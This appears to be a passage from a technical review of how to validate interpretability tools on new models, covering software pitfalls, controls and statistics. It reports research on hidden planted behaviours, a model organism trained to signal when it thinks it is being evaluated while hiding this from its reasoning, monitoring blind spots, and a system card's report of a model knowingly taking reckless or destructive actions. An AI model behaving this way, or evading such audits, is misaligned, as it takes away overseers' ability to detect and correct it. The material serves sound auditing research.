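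The tools' success still varied widely with the training method. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led an investigator to the right quirk 41% of the time on the directly trained models. Szablewski and colleagues then trained 96 "students" from the other base model on the outputs of these models and of prompted ones. The oracle succeeded 16% of the time on students of trained models, and 6% when the teacher had learned its quirk through DPO. The seventh method also tended to produce models that were hard to interpret. Results from steering, the logit lens and the J-lens varied with the training method too, and SAEs gave little usable signal on any of the models.

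Changing the order of the training data made little difference, though the team tested this on only one quirk. Changing the base model sometimes reversed which training methods gave the most readable quirks. Mixing in unrelated data lowered the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and left it about the same in four, although researchers had expected the added data to make quirks harder to find.

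A success rate measured on one kind of model organism therefore depends partly on the training recipe. Szablewski and colleagues suspect that ordinary fine-tuning makes quirks easy to read because its data has an unnatural style, which a student model doesn't pick up from its teacher's normal writing. If so, a tool validated only on such models may miss a behaviour that arose gradually in training, and finding nothing would be poor evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. The J-lens's advantage on the hidden behaviours that Petrowitsch and colleagues planted in Qwen3.5-4B may also depend on the training recipe. Most of the best results also came from comparing a model with the original model, which an auditor may not have. All this evidence comes from small models with harmless quirks, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in a frontier model.

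### When a finding about one circuit generalises

A circuit described by its address can't carry over to a new run. The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there's no reason for head 2 of layer 4 to do the same job after retraining. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposed five ways in which circuits in two models might correspond:

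- Function: they do the same job, wherever they are.
- Development: they form at a similar point in training.
- Position: they sit in the same layer, or at a similar fraction of the depth.
- Relation: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configuration: they occupy a similar region of the space of weights.

For Trott, two circuits must at least perform the same function to count as the same. He tested two other criteria, timing and position, by looking for heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds of four Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in all four models, slightly earlier in the larger ones. Their position was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 under some seeds and in layer 4 under others.

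This is close to a best case, because the mechanism is very simple and the training data was the same throughout. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the predictions. More complex findings have varied more between model families. Function vectors, for example, needed far more attention heads in Mistral v0.3 7B than in GPT-J. Even closely related models can differ. Only one of NVIDIA's two Nemotron Nano models used recurrent memory as a second route to an answer. Scale can matter too. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash lacks the dominant stream found in small hyper-connection models.

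### A check for each kind of reuse

The way to check a fitted object before reusing it is to compare it with a freshly fitted one on the kind of text the new model will process. A short refit is often enough, judging by the 5 million tokens used for Mistral. The comparison needs to cover the direction or behaviour under study as well as the average loss, and to keep the tokens with very large activations. If the object works only through a map, the check should also carry a random direction through the same map and compute the coverage score. A low score means the map needs more relevant prompts, but a high score doesn't guarantee success, because coverage didn't predict which pairs of models would do well under the same map.

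A refitted method should be tested with a positive control on the new model, with the layer and strength chosen again for that model. Refusal is a suitable control in most chat models, but whether the model refuses harmful requests needs to be checked first. Mistral 7B refused only 9% of them, and its refusal direction had little effect at any depth. A tool for finding hidden behaviours needs several positive controls. These should be models trained from the same base model by different methods, including a student of a DPO-trained teacher. The tool's score on each should be reported separately, because an average would hide a failure on one training method.

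A conclusion drawn from one training run needs a new experiment before it is applied to another. Researchers can state the conclusion in terms of what the components do, without head or entry numbers, then find the components in the new model that fit this description and repeat the original intervention on them. If the conclusion rests on an SAE entry's label, they can collect the texts that activate the entry in the new model and check whether the label still describes them. It also helps to train a second SAE with a different seed and look for a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to the original entry's direction is at least 0.7. If there isn't one, the label may describe a direction that only the first SAE happened to learn.

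## Is the software measuring the right quantity?

When an interpretability tool's code runs on a new model, it can read the wrong array of numbers without raising an error.

### How code returns the wrong tensor

Researchers usually record activations with hooks, small functions that run whenever a chosen layer runs. What a hook receives depends on the model's code, so a software update can change it. Most open models run on Transformers, a Hugging Face library. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that from version 4.54, the layers of Qwen and Llama models returned a plain tensor instead of a tuple (a short list) containing the tensor, and that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

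Suppose a program steers eight prompts at once by adding a vector to item 0 of a layer's output. In the old version, item 0 is the tensor for all eight prompts. In the new version, it is the tensor for the first prompt only, so the program steers just that prompt. If all eight prompts respond equally to steering, the average effect falls to an eighth of what it was, and the user may conclude that the vector is weak.

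The same hook name can also refer to different vectors in different models. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, has a compatibility mode in which names such as "hook_attn_in" normally refer to the residual stream before normalisation. On post-norm designs such as OLMo 2, these names refer to the stream after attention, according to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*.

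The input can be wrong too. The input to many models should start with a special marker. TransformerLens' *Contributing* warns that Cohere's configuration file has this marker switched off, but the tokenizer adds it anyway. An extra marker shifts every token by one position, so a program that reads the fourth token gets a different token. Printing the token IDs for one prompt shows whether the marker is there.

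### Silent errors in looped models

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* describes four ways in which a model that reuses its layers can produce wrong results without an error:

- A standard recorder stores one activation per layer, so in Ouro it keeps only the last of each layer's four runs.
- Huginn's code has one phase that tracks gradients and one that doesn't. If the user gives the number of passes as a single number, all of them go into the phase without gradients, and every Jacobian through the recurrence is exactly zero. Requesting (0, 16) instead of 16 fixes this.
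- Huginn draws a new random starting state on every run, so two runs on the same prompt are different calculations. In a patching experiment, the difference could look like an effect of the patch. The fix is to set the random seed before each run.
- Gradient checkpointing saves memory by discarding activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. (It is unrelated to saved checkpoints of the weights.) The recomputation fires the hooks a second time, so a program that counts runs to tell the passes apart loses its place. This option has to stay off.

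A J-lens whose Jacobians are all zero still returns scores, but they are the same for every input, because multiplying any activation by a zero matrix gives zero.

### Folding and centring

TransformerLens can rewrite a model's weights to make the model easier to analyse, and it used to do this by default. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) reports that the library's new loading method keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the rewriting. The same analysis can therefore produce different intermediate numbers after an upgrade.

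Two of the changes concern LayerNorm, which computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\bar x\,\mathbf 1}{s(x)}+\beta$$

Here $\bar x$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, $s(x)$ is the standard deviation of the entries, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned gains and offsets. Folding moves the gains and offsets into the matrix $W$ and bias $b$ that come next. If $n$ is the vector before the gains,

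$$W(\gamma\odot n+\beta)+b=\big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,n+(W\beta+b)$$

Folding $\gamma$ into the weights gives the same result, but analysis code has to match the version of the weights it runs on. Code that multiplies by $\gamma$ after folding applies the gains twice, and code written for folded weights omits them if it runs on the originals.

Centring changes every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream so that what it writes has a mean of zero. Let $P=I-\frac1d\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$, the matrix that subtracts the mean from a vector with $d$ entries. Wherever the original model writes $c$, the centred model writes $Pc$. The stream is a sum, so it becomes $Ph$ wherever it was $h$. LayerNorm starts by subtracting the mean, and $P(Ph)=Ph$ because the mean of $Ph$ is already zero. Therefore

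$$\mathrm{LN}(Ph)=\mathrm{LN}(h)$$

Every layer receives the same input as before, and so does the unembedding, which leaves the model's output unchanged.

RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so this argument fails. Take $h=(3,1)$, which becomes $(1,-1)$ after centring. With gains of 1 and offsets of 0, LayerNorm turns both vectors into $(1,-1)$. RMSNorm turns the original into $(1.34,0.45)$ and the centred one into $(1,-1)$, so centring changes the sign of the second entry. The two RMSNorm results agree only if $h$ already has zero mean. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) use the zero-mean case in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*. Once the layers before a LayerNorm produce outputs with zero mean, RMSNorm can replace it without changing the model's function.

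TransformerLens skips this centring, with a warning, if the model uses RMSNorm (*Coverage for transformer_lens/ 77%*). A later listing of its code switches off both folding and centring for OLMo 2 (*Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*). OLMo 2's layers read the residual stream without normalising it first, so there are no gains to fold into the next matrix, and the stream's mean can affect the result.

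The later listing also makes an exception for models that cap their logits. Normally, the library can centre the unembedding, which lowers every score by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Gemma 2, however, passes its scores through the function $c\tanh(z/c)$. With $c=30$, scores of 40 and 20 become 26.1 and 17.5, a gap of 8.6. If centring first lowers both by 30, they become 9.6 and −9.6, and the gap grows to 19.3, which changes the probabilities. Someone had to add each of these exceptions by hand, and a new architecture may need one that doesn't exist yet.

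Even a valid rewrite of a model's weights can break a tool fitted to the original activations. Centring removes the mean from the middle-layer vectors, so an SAE trained with that mean present receives inputs without it. Another step moves each attention head's constant bias into a bias shared by the whole layer, which changes the heads' individual contributions but not the layer's total output. The compatibility guide recommends centring for studying the length of residual vectors, but *further comments*, the library's notes on these steps, expresses doubt that removing the mean is useful.

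### Documented differences from the original model

Older versions of TransformerLens reimplemented every architecture, and Larson describes any divergence from the Hugging Face version as a latent source of bugs. The newer versions wrap the original code instead. This removes one source of error, but users have also traced differences to hardware, batching and configuration:

- In mistovek016's *Qwen gives nonsensical output when used on 'mps'*, a user reports that Qwen produced gibberish on an Apple graphics processor but worked normally on an NVIDIA one. The library's code now warns that the Apple option can give silently incorrect results.
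- Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave different results for a batch of prompts than for the same prompts run one at a time, as louislichen reports in *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel*. A proposed fix worked for left padding (filler tokens that make prompts equally long), but the problem returned when the user ran a version of the model with a transcoder, a learned substitute for part of a layer.
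- A comment on *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* explains that TransformerLens overwrites a constant called epsilon when it loads the modified GPT-2. The user has to reset it by hand, or the normalisation that the fine-tuning removed comes back.
- Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, had logit errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision, according to TransformerLens' *Special Cases*. A tiny rounding error can make the router choose a different expert, which turns it into a much larger one. The suggested remedies are to leave the weights as they were or to use higher precision.

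An author can easily introduce such an error with Gemma. The model multiplies its embeddings by the square root of their width, and the compatibility guide warns authors against multiplying them again. For a width of 2,304, the second multiplication would make the recorded embeddings 48 times too large.

### Low precision and fused attention

Large models usually run in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. Between 512 and 1,024 it can represent only multiples of 4, so adding 1 to an entry of 1,000 leaves it at 1,000. This rounding can erase a component's contribution to an outlier coordinate, and the contributions in direct logit attribution may not add up exactly to the score.

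Fused attention code, such as Flash Attention, calculates the attention layer's output in blocks and never stores the full table of attention weights, so a hook cannot record it. Reading the table requires "eager" attention, a slower version that stores it. Dumas warns that nnterp's access to the table depends on details of the original code, such as a variable's name, and may break when Hugging Face releases a new version.

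Switching between these options changes the numbers slightly even if the code is correct. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives typical differences between its wrapped models and the originals:

| Number format and attention code | Usual largest difference |
|---|---|
| float32, eager | Below 0.00005 |
| float32, fused | Below 0.0005 |
| bfloat16, eager | Below 0.01 |

With float32 and eager attention, a difference of 0.0001 or more is suspicious. To find out whether a difference comes from a bug or from rounding, the guide recommends running both versions in float64, which keeps about 16 significant digits instead of 7. Rounding errors then shrink by roughly eight orders of magnitude, while an error in the code stays about the same size. Running this comparison before switching to bfloat16 makes sense because rounding there can hide a small bug.

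### Validation built into the libraries

nnterp, which gives models from different families the same interface, runs four tests whenever it loads a model. They check that outputs have the expected shapes, that attention weights sum to 1, that interventions change the output, and that skipping layers preserves causality. These tests caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the first day. But a wrong vector can have the right shape and affect the output too, as OLMo 2's MLP output does before normalisation. Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks and accepts that subtle bugs may get past them.

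TransformerLens compares each wrapped model with the Hugging Face original. According to its contributing guide, the model must score 100% on the forward calculation and at least 75% on each of two other groups of tests, one for hooks and gradients and one for rewritten weights. Both groups also require the logits and the loss to match. A fourth group rates the text the model generates. A low score there never fails the model, though according to the guide it can point to a real bug. Since a model can pass with 75%, users need to look at the individual scores.

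Test coverage is weaker for recurrent models. A comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py* explains that the tests assume transformer-shaped hooks and weights, so developers can exempt other architectures from some or all of them. Hybrid models need care because their layers differ, and TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module* advises against assuming that the first layer is representative.

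### Tests and their pass conditions

A user can run the following tests on any model whose weights and code are available. Two of them apply only to the J-lens.

| Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Run one prompt twice | The outputs are identical |
| Apply the model's own output layers to the recorded final state | The result is exactly the model's own logits |
| Compare the library's logits with the original model's | They differ by less than 0.0001 in float32 with eager attention |
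| Run a prompt alone and in a batch | The outputs differ only by rounding |
| Replace an activation with itself | The output doesn't change |
| Set the J-lens's matrix to the identity | The scores are exactly the logit lens's |
| Compare a J-lens derivative with a finite difference | They agree to about one part in a million in float64 |
| Compare the recordings from every layer and pass | No two are identical |

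The comparison with the original model needs either unmodified weights or log-probabilities in place of logits, because centring the unembedding shifts the logits. Folding preserves them apart from rounding, although TransformerLens' compatibility guide attributes the mismatch in logits after rewriting the weights to folding.

A single test can miss some faults. A recorder that keeps only Ouro's last pass still reproduces the logits, because they depend on the final state. The user therefore also needs to check that the recordings from different passes are distinct. Similarly, replacing an activation with itself leaves the output unchanged if the patch works, but the output also stays unchanged if the program never applies the patch. The user also needs to patch in an activation from another prompt and check that the output changes.

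The identity test checks how the J-lens turns a vector into scores. It can't reveal an error in the Jacobian, because it replaces the Jacobian. The finite-difference test covers that part. Let $f$ be the function that carries a middle-layer activation $h$ to the last layer on one prompt, and let $J$ be its Jacobian before any averaging. For a random direction $v$ and a small number $\varepsilon$,

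$$Jv\approx\frac{f(h+\varepsilon v)-f(h-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

For example, the derivative of $x^3$ at 1 is 3, and the formula gives 3.0001 with $\varepsilon=0.01$. This test would expose Huginn's zero Jacobians, because changing the activation still changes the last layer even if the software isn't tracking gradients. A few random directions are enough for a quick check, whereas testing all 4,096 columns of a Jacobian would take 8,192 runs.

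The formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so the result is sensitive to rounding error. Near 1,000, neighbouring float32 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a true change of 0.0001 comes out as 0.00006 or 0.00012. The GPT-2 replication of the J-lens needed float64 for this reason. A larger $\varepsilon$ reduces the rounding error but lets the function's curvature affect the result, so it helps to repeat the test with two or three values of $\varepsilon$.

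If the library's logits don't match the original's, the TransformerLens debugging guide recommends starting with a single token, recording both versions' outputs after every layer, and finding the first place where they differ. A difference in the embeddings often means a scale factor is missing. If the queries, keys and values match but the attention output doesn't, the code may have the wrong number of key and value heads. If the versions match until the library rewrites the weights, turning on the rewriting steps one at a time will show which one causes the difference.

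## What does a passed or failed check prove, and in what order should checks be run?

Even when the software is correct, a tool's output may give no information about the new model, so further checks are needed. However, a working tool can fail these checks, and a broken one can pass them.

How much a pass proves depends on how often broken tools also pass. Suppose a tool has a 50% chance of working on a new model. If 90% of working tools and 60% of broken ones pass a check, a pass raises that chance to only 60%. If 80% of working tools and 10% of broken ones pass another check, a pass raises it to 89%. The second check is more informative, even though it wrongly fails twice as many working tools. These rates are invented, and the real ones are rarely known, but there are documented cases of broken tools passing and working tools failing.

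### A working lens with 2% agreement

How closely a lens's output matches its target doesn't reliably show whether the lens preserves a particular concept. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid used a J-lens to carry vectors across 39 layers of Qwen3.6-27B. The top word matched the model's final choice only 2% of the time, which would normally mean the lens was useless over that distance, but it still carried the concept "Italy" from the riddle about the boot-shaped country. The vectors carried across Ouro's loop boundary matched their target better overall, but "Italy" had only about a tenth of its strength in the target state and was indistinguishable from control words.

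Overall scores can mislead because they combine thousands of directions, while a concept may depend on only a few. Suppose an activation is spread equally over 1,000 directions, ten of which represent concepts. If a lens keeps only those ten, its output has a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{10/1000} = 0.1$ with the original activation, yet all ten concepts are readable. If it keeps only the other 990, the similarity is 0.995, but none of the concepts is readable.

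For this reason, Wang and Reid use overall scores only to compare lenses at equal distances. They accept a reading if it ranks a known word well above chance and if changing the activation along that word's direction changes the model's behaviour.

### Passing for the wrong reason

A lens can get a better rank score by listing common words. In the GPT-2 replication of the J-lens, the J-lens and the logit lens each added a fixed bias to every word's score. The bias for a given word was the same in both lenses, and it correlated strongly (0.66) with how common the word was. Subtracting it worsened the logit lens's rank for the right word at the first layer from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992, in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The logit lens still beat the J-lens at all 11 layers, so the comparison held, but the original rank of 43 had made the first layer look much closer to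 the answer than it was.

Passing a check also proves less if the same criterion helped to build the tool. The J++-lens is fitted to favour coherent readings, and a later step filters out spurious words, according to Anthropic's October 2026 note. The note also reports that the lens recovers intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than the J-lens. But a coherent word list without spurious words is partly a product of the fitting and filtering, so it is weaker evidence that the lens works on a new model.

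### Predicting a hidden marker

A November 2026 study of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, produced both kinds of error. Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often the model mentions being tested in its written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

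Donnelly and colleagues made a model whose awareness of being evaluated could be checked. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that write "§" in an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training stopped it from discussing the marker in its reasoning and, in most cases, from discussing the evaluation there. How often the model wrote the marker depended strongly on the system prompt. On one set of harmful requests, it wrote the marker in 5% of answers by default, in 94% when told in the prompt that it was being evaluated, and in none when told that it wasn't.

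They then tried to predict the marker from activations recorded before the model wrote it, using tools built on the original Qwen model. The table shows the best median AUROC across four datasets, measured at the last position before the model's reasoning. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Tool | Versions tried | Best median |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 10 | 0.661 |
| J-lens | 22 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 18 | 0.632 |

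The J-lens versions differed in which words they counted. With a list of evaluation words from Anthropic's work, the median was 0.531, close to guessing. With a longer list, and with the score for words about deployment subtracted, it was 0.717. The lens and the activations were the same, so a user who had tried only the first list would have wrongly concluded that the lens carried no useful signal. The longer list may not account for all of the gain, because the subtraction changed too.

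The 0.717 is also biased upward, because Donnelly and colleagues chose the best of 22 versions using the same data that produced the score. If 22 useless versions each had an independent 5% chance of passing a threshold by luck, there would be a 68% chance that at least one passed. The real versions overlap, so the risk is lower, but a user still needs to choose the word list on separate prompts from those used to score it.

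One probe would have looked like an excellent detector if the researchers had tested it only on BBH, a collection of reasoning problems. It scored 0.931 on BBH but only 0.44–0.49 on the other three datasets. The BBH prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the marker with an AUROC of 0.973.

The same probe also shows that a direction can fail a reading test and still be useful for steering. Its direction, which came from contrasting statements such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", couldn't reliably predict the behaviour. But steering with it one way raised the marker rate on the harmful requests from 5% to 41%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.2%.

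Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the tools is reliable, even in a fairly easy setting where the model relied on conspicuous cues. Part of the problem may be the marker used as the label. The marker tended to appear on prompts that the original model had called test questions (correlation 0.42), but not on those where the model had suspected the user of testing it (−0.09). A tool that correctly detected such suspicion would therefore score badly against this marker.

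### Three readings of a null result

A tool may find nothing because there is nothing to find. Wang and Reid distinguish three other explanations, each calling for a different response.

A check can fail because the model is unable to do the task. When asked what currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, Huginn answered "the Euro", and the J-lens showed almost no sign of "Italy" at any of the 67 layers it covered. Since the answer was wrong, the most likely explanation is that Huginn never worked out the country, and the result is not evidence against the lens.

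The tool may decode only part of what the model represents. Wang and Reid measured how many words a model can represent at once by giving each model lists of 20 words and counting how many the lens could recover. The original J-lens study had found about 25 words in Claude.

| Model | Parameters | Words found by rank | Words found by reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 2.6 billion | 2.4 | 4.9 |
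| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.6 | 27 billion | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The reconstruction method uses the same lens but rebuilds each activation from a small number of word directions. It at least doubled every count, so the counts measure what each method can extract, not how much the models remember. An English word list would also miss some information, because Qwen represented Italy partly with a Chinese token for the currency question.

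Finally, the tool may be unable to show a certain kind of content. Wang and Reid asked the three models to think of a concept that wasn't needed to predict the next word, and the J-lens found no trace of it in any of them. They argue that this limit is inherent to the J-lens, which is computed from derivatives of the output and so can't show content that isn't affecting the next word.

That explanation seems too strong. The matrix doesn't change after it is fitted, so it should show a concept whenever the concept lies along a direction that usually affects the output, even if the model isn't using the concept at that moment. Wang and Reid's own results table also lists the original study as detecting such concepts in Claude. The three models may have been unable to do the task or have stored the concept along other directions. A narrower version of the limitation still matters for safety.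 According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, a research round-up, the J-lens's designers concede that well-practised misaligned behaviour may not pass through the representations the lens reads.

To tell these explanations apart, a user can first check that the model gives the right answer, then decode the same activations another way, such as with a probe. If the probe finds the concept on new prompts and the lens doesn't, the lens is at fault. If neither finds it, the cause remains unclear. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

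### Zero successes in 97 trials

Even a well-designed test limits a claim only as far as its sample size allows. If the true success rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Trials, all failures | Highest plausible success rate |
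|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 97 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 97 trials are from another of Wang and Reid's experiments. They inserted a concept into Huginn's activations and asked the model what it was thinking of. The inserted concept never ranked among the model's top 100 words, so the true rate could still be as high as 3%. (A two-sided 95% interval would put the limit at 3.7%.)

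This null result on Huginn is better supported than most. The same test succeeded on Ouro, which gave the inserted concept as its top word 31% of the time, so the method can detect a success. The insertion also affected Huginn, improving the concept's median rank from 40,666 to 16,258. The null result still applies only to concepts like the 97 tested, in this checkpoint and with this insertion method.

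By the same formula, a tool that finds all of 20 planted behaviours could still miss up to 14% of similar ones. If it finds all of only three planted behaviours, it could miss up to 63%.

### Networks with a known answer

A positive control requires a case whose right answer is known, and the answer is known most completely when a network's weights are constructed rather than trained. *The Transformer Cookbook* collects ways to write an algorithm directly into a transformer's weights, and a compiler can do this automatically from a short program. The designer knows every intermediate value and where it is stored, so if a tool misses one, the error is in the tool.

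Success on a hand-built network is weak evidence about a trained model, because hand-built networks are usually much tidier. Suppose a hand-built network adds two numbers and stores the carried 1 in coordinate 7. A tool that lists the most active coordinates will find it. A trained model may spread the same information over hundreds of coordinates that also hold other concepts, and a second component may compute it as a backup. Rotating the hand-built network's residual stream, and every matrix that touches it, makes the test harder. In a network without normalisation, this leaves the output unchanged but spreads the carried 1 over many coordinates. If the tool fails only after the rotation, it was relying on the designer's choice of coordinates.

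Planted behaviours are more realistic because they sit inside a trained language model. The researcher knows the behaviour but not how the model represents it, so a failure could come from the tool or from a wrong guess about the representation. How easily a tool finds the behaviour also depends on how the model was trained. Questions with a known intermediate step, like the boot riddle, need neither an artificial network nor artificial training. But the researcher has to infer that the model took that step, since it might have memorised the answer.

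Using more than one kind of control is sensible. If a tool fails on a hand-built network that meets its assumptions, the tool has a basic fault. If it succeeds there but fails on planted behaviours, it may still be useful for simple concepts.

### Should a tool work on every architecture?

Some researchers argue that a good interpretability method should apply to any architecture. Different architectures trained on the same data seem to learn somewhat similar algorithms, so a method that doesn't depend on the architecture is more likely to describe the algorithm than the details of one implementation. Tools built around transformers will also be less useful if a different architecture leads to much more capable AI.

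Others think this matters little because the hard part is understanding any capable language model for the first time, and understanding a second design will be much easier. Developers may also need only one interpretable model at each level of capability, if they can make a good enough case for using that model instead of the others.

There is little evidence that a tool's results are more likely to be valid because the tool can be applied to many models. A sparse autoencoder can be trained on vectors from any network, and it produced interpretable-looking features even from transformers with random weights. The J-lens needs only derivatives, yet it failed at Ouro's loop boundaries, apparently because of how the developers trained the model.

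Adapting a tool often takes little computing time. Wang and Reid fitted Ouro's lenses in under three hours, and repairing layer-wise relevance propagation for Mamba took three changes to the backward pass. Most of the work is finding out whether the adapted tool is right. Wang and Reid had to deal with several silent errors and choose new targets for the lenses. A general tool saves some engineering but needs the same validation, so on present evidence generality is convenient but not necessary.

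### What developers report

Developers base public safety claims on interpretability tools. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic states that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The claim about awareness is reliable only to the extent that the tools are valid on Mythos 5.

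Some of Anthropic's tools are fitted separately to each model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the model under study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. They did this for three Claude models and used the tool in the pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. Because the training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, they checked their findings with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts. They also ran a positive control, in which AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with the tool than without it.

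Other tools fit the target model less closely. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic used an earlier version of the model to describe its activations. The earlier version could invent content, so Anthropic treated a concept as well supported if the descriptions mentioned it consistently at several positions. Consistency helps rule out a one-off invention, but a mismatch between the two versions could cause the same error at every position.

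Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts*, raises another problem with the same card. The card doesn't report the results of its two main sets of tools together for the episodes most relevant to alignment, so readers can't tell whether the tools agree in those episodes.

These accounts describe fitting tools afresh, comparing methods and running a positive control. They don't show whether any developer repeats a fixed set of validity checks on every new model.

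Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He says concern about this trend makes it more urgent to improve and evaluate tools that read activations. The trend also makes those tools harder to check, because researchers have less written reasoning to compare their output with.

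### An order for the checks

The following order starts with the checks whose failures are easiest to interpret:

1. **Software.** Confirm that the recorded vectors reproduce the model's own scores. If they don't, stop and fix the code, because no later result can be trusted.
2. **Architecture.** Write down how each layer updates the model's state, and find the vector the tool needs. If there isn't one, adapt the tool and go back to step 1.
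3. **Representation.** Fit the tool and test it layer by layer on new text, using known concepts as well as an overall score. If only the overall score is poor, continue. If the known concepts are missing at some layers, exclude those layers, and if they are missing everywhere, stop.
4. **Untrained control.** Run the tool on a model with random weights. If the score is about the same, drop any claim about what training produced. The tool may still show that the information can be decoded.
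5. **Positive control.** Test the tool on cases with known answers, including some that the target model can solve. If it misses them, don't treat its failure to find something as evidence of absence. A positive finding can still go on to step 6.
6. **Causal test on the target model.** Change the activation in the way the tool suggests, and compare the effect with that of an unrelated change of equal size. If the behaviour doesn't change as predicted, claim only that the information is readable.

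Each step rules out a possible explanation for a later failure. For example, if a positive control fails before anyone has checked the software, the cause could be a bug, the wrong vector or the tool itself. The order can change when some checks take much longer than others. Training an SAE on random models may take days, so a quick positive control could come first.

Step 6 needs the unrelated change because almost any large disturbance can alter an answer. When Wang and Reid removed the direction for a concept in the prompt, Qwen kept 72% of its correct answers. When they removed the direction for an unrelated word, it kept all of them, so the effect depended on which direction they removed. A null result at this step may also mean the intervention was too narrow, as it was when they removed a single direction from Ouro's second loop.

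The user needs to set the pass mark, the word lists and the number of trials before seeing the results. After a repair, the checks should start again from the first step the repair affects, with new prompts. Limiting the number of repairs in advance also helps, because a user who keeps adjusting a useless tool will eventually find a version that passes by luck.
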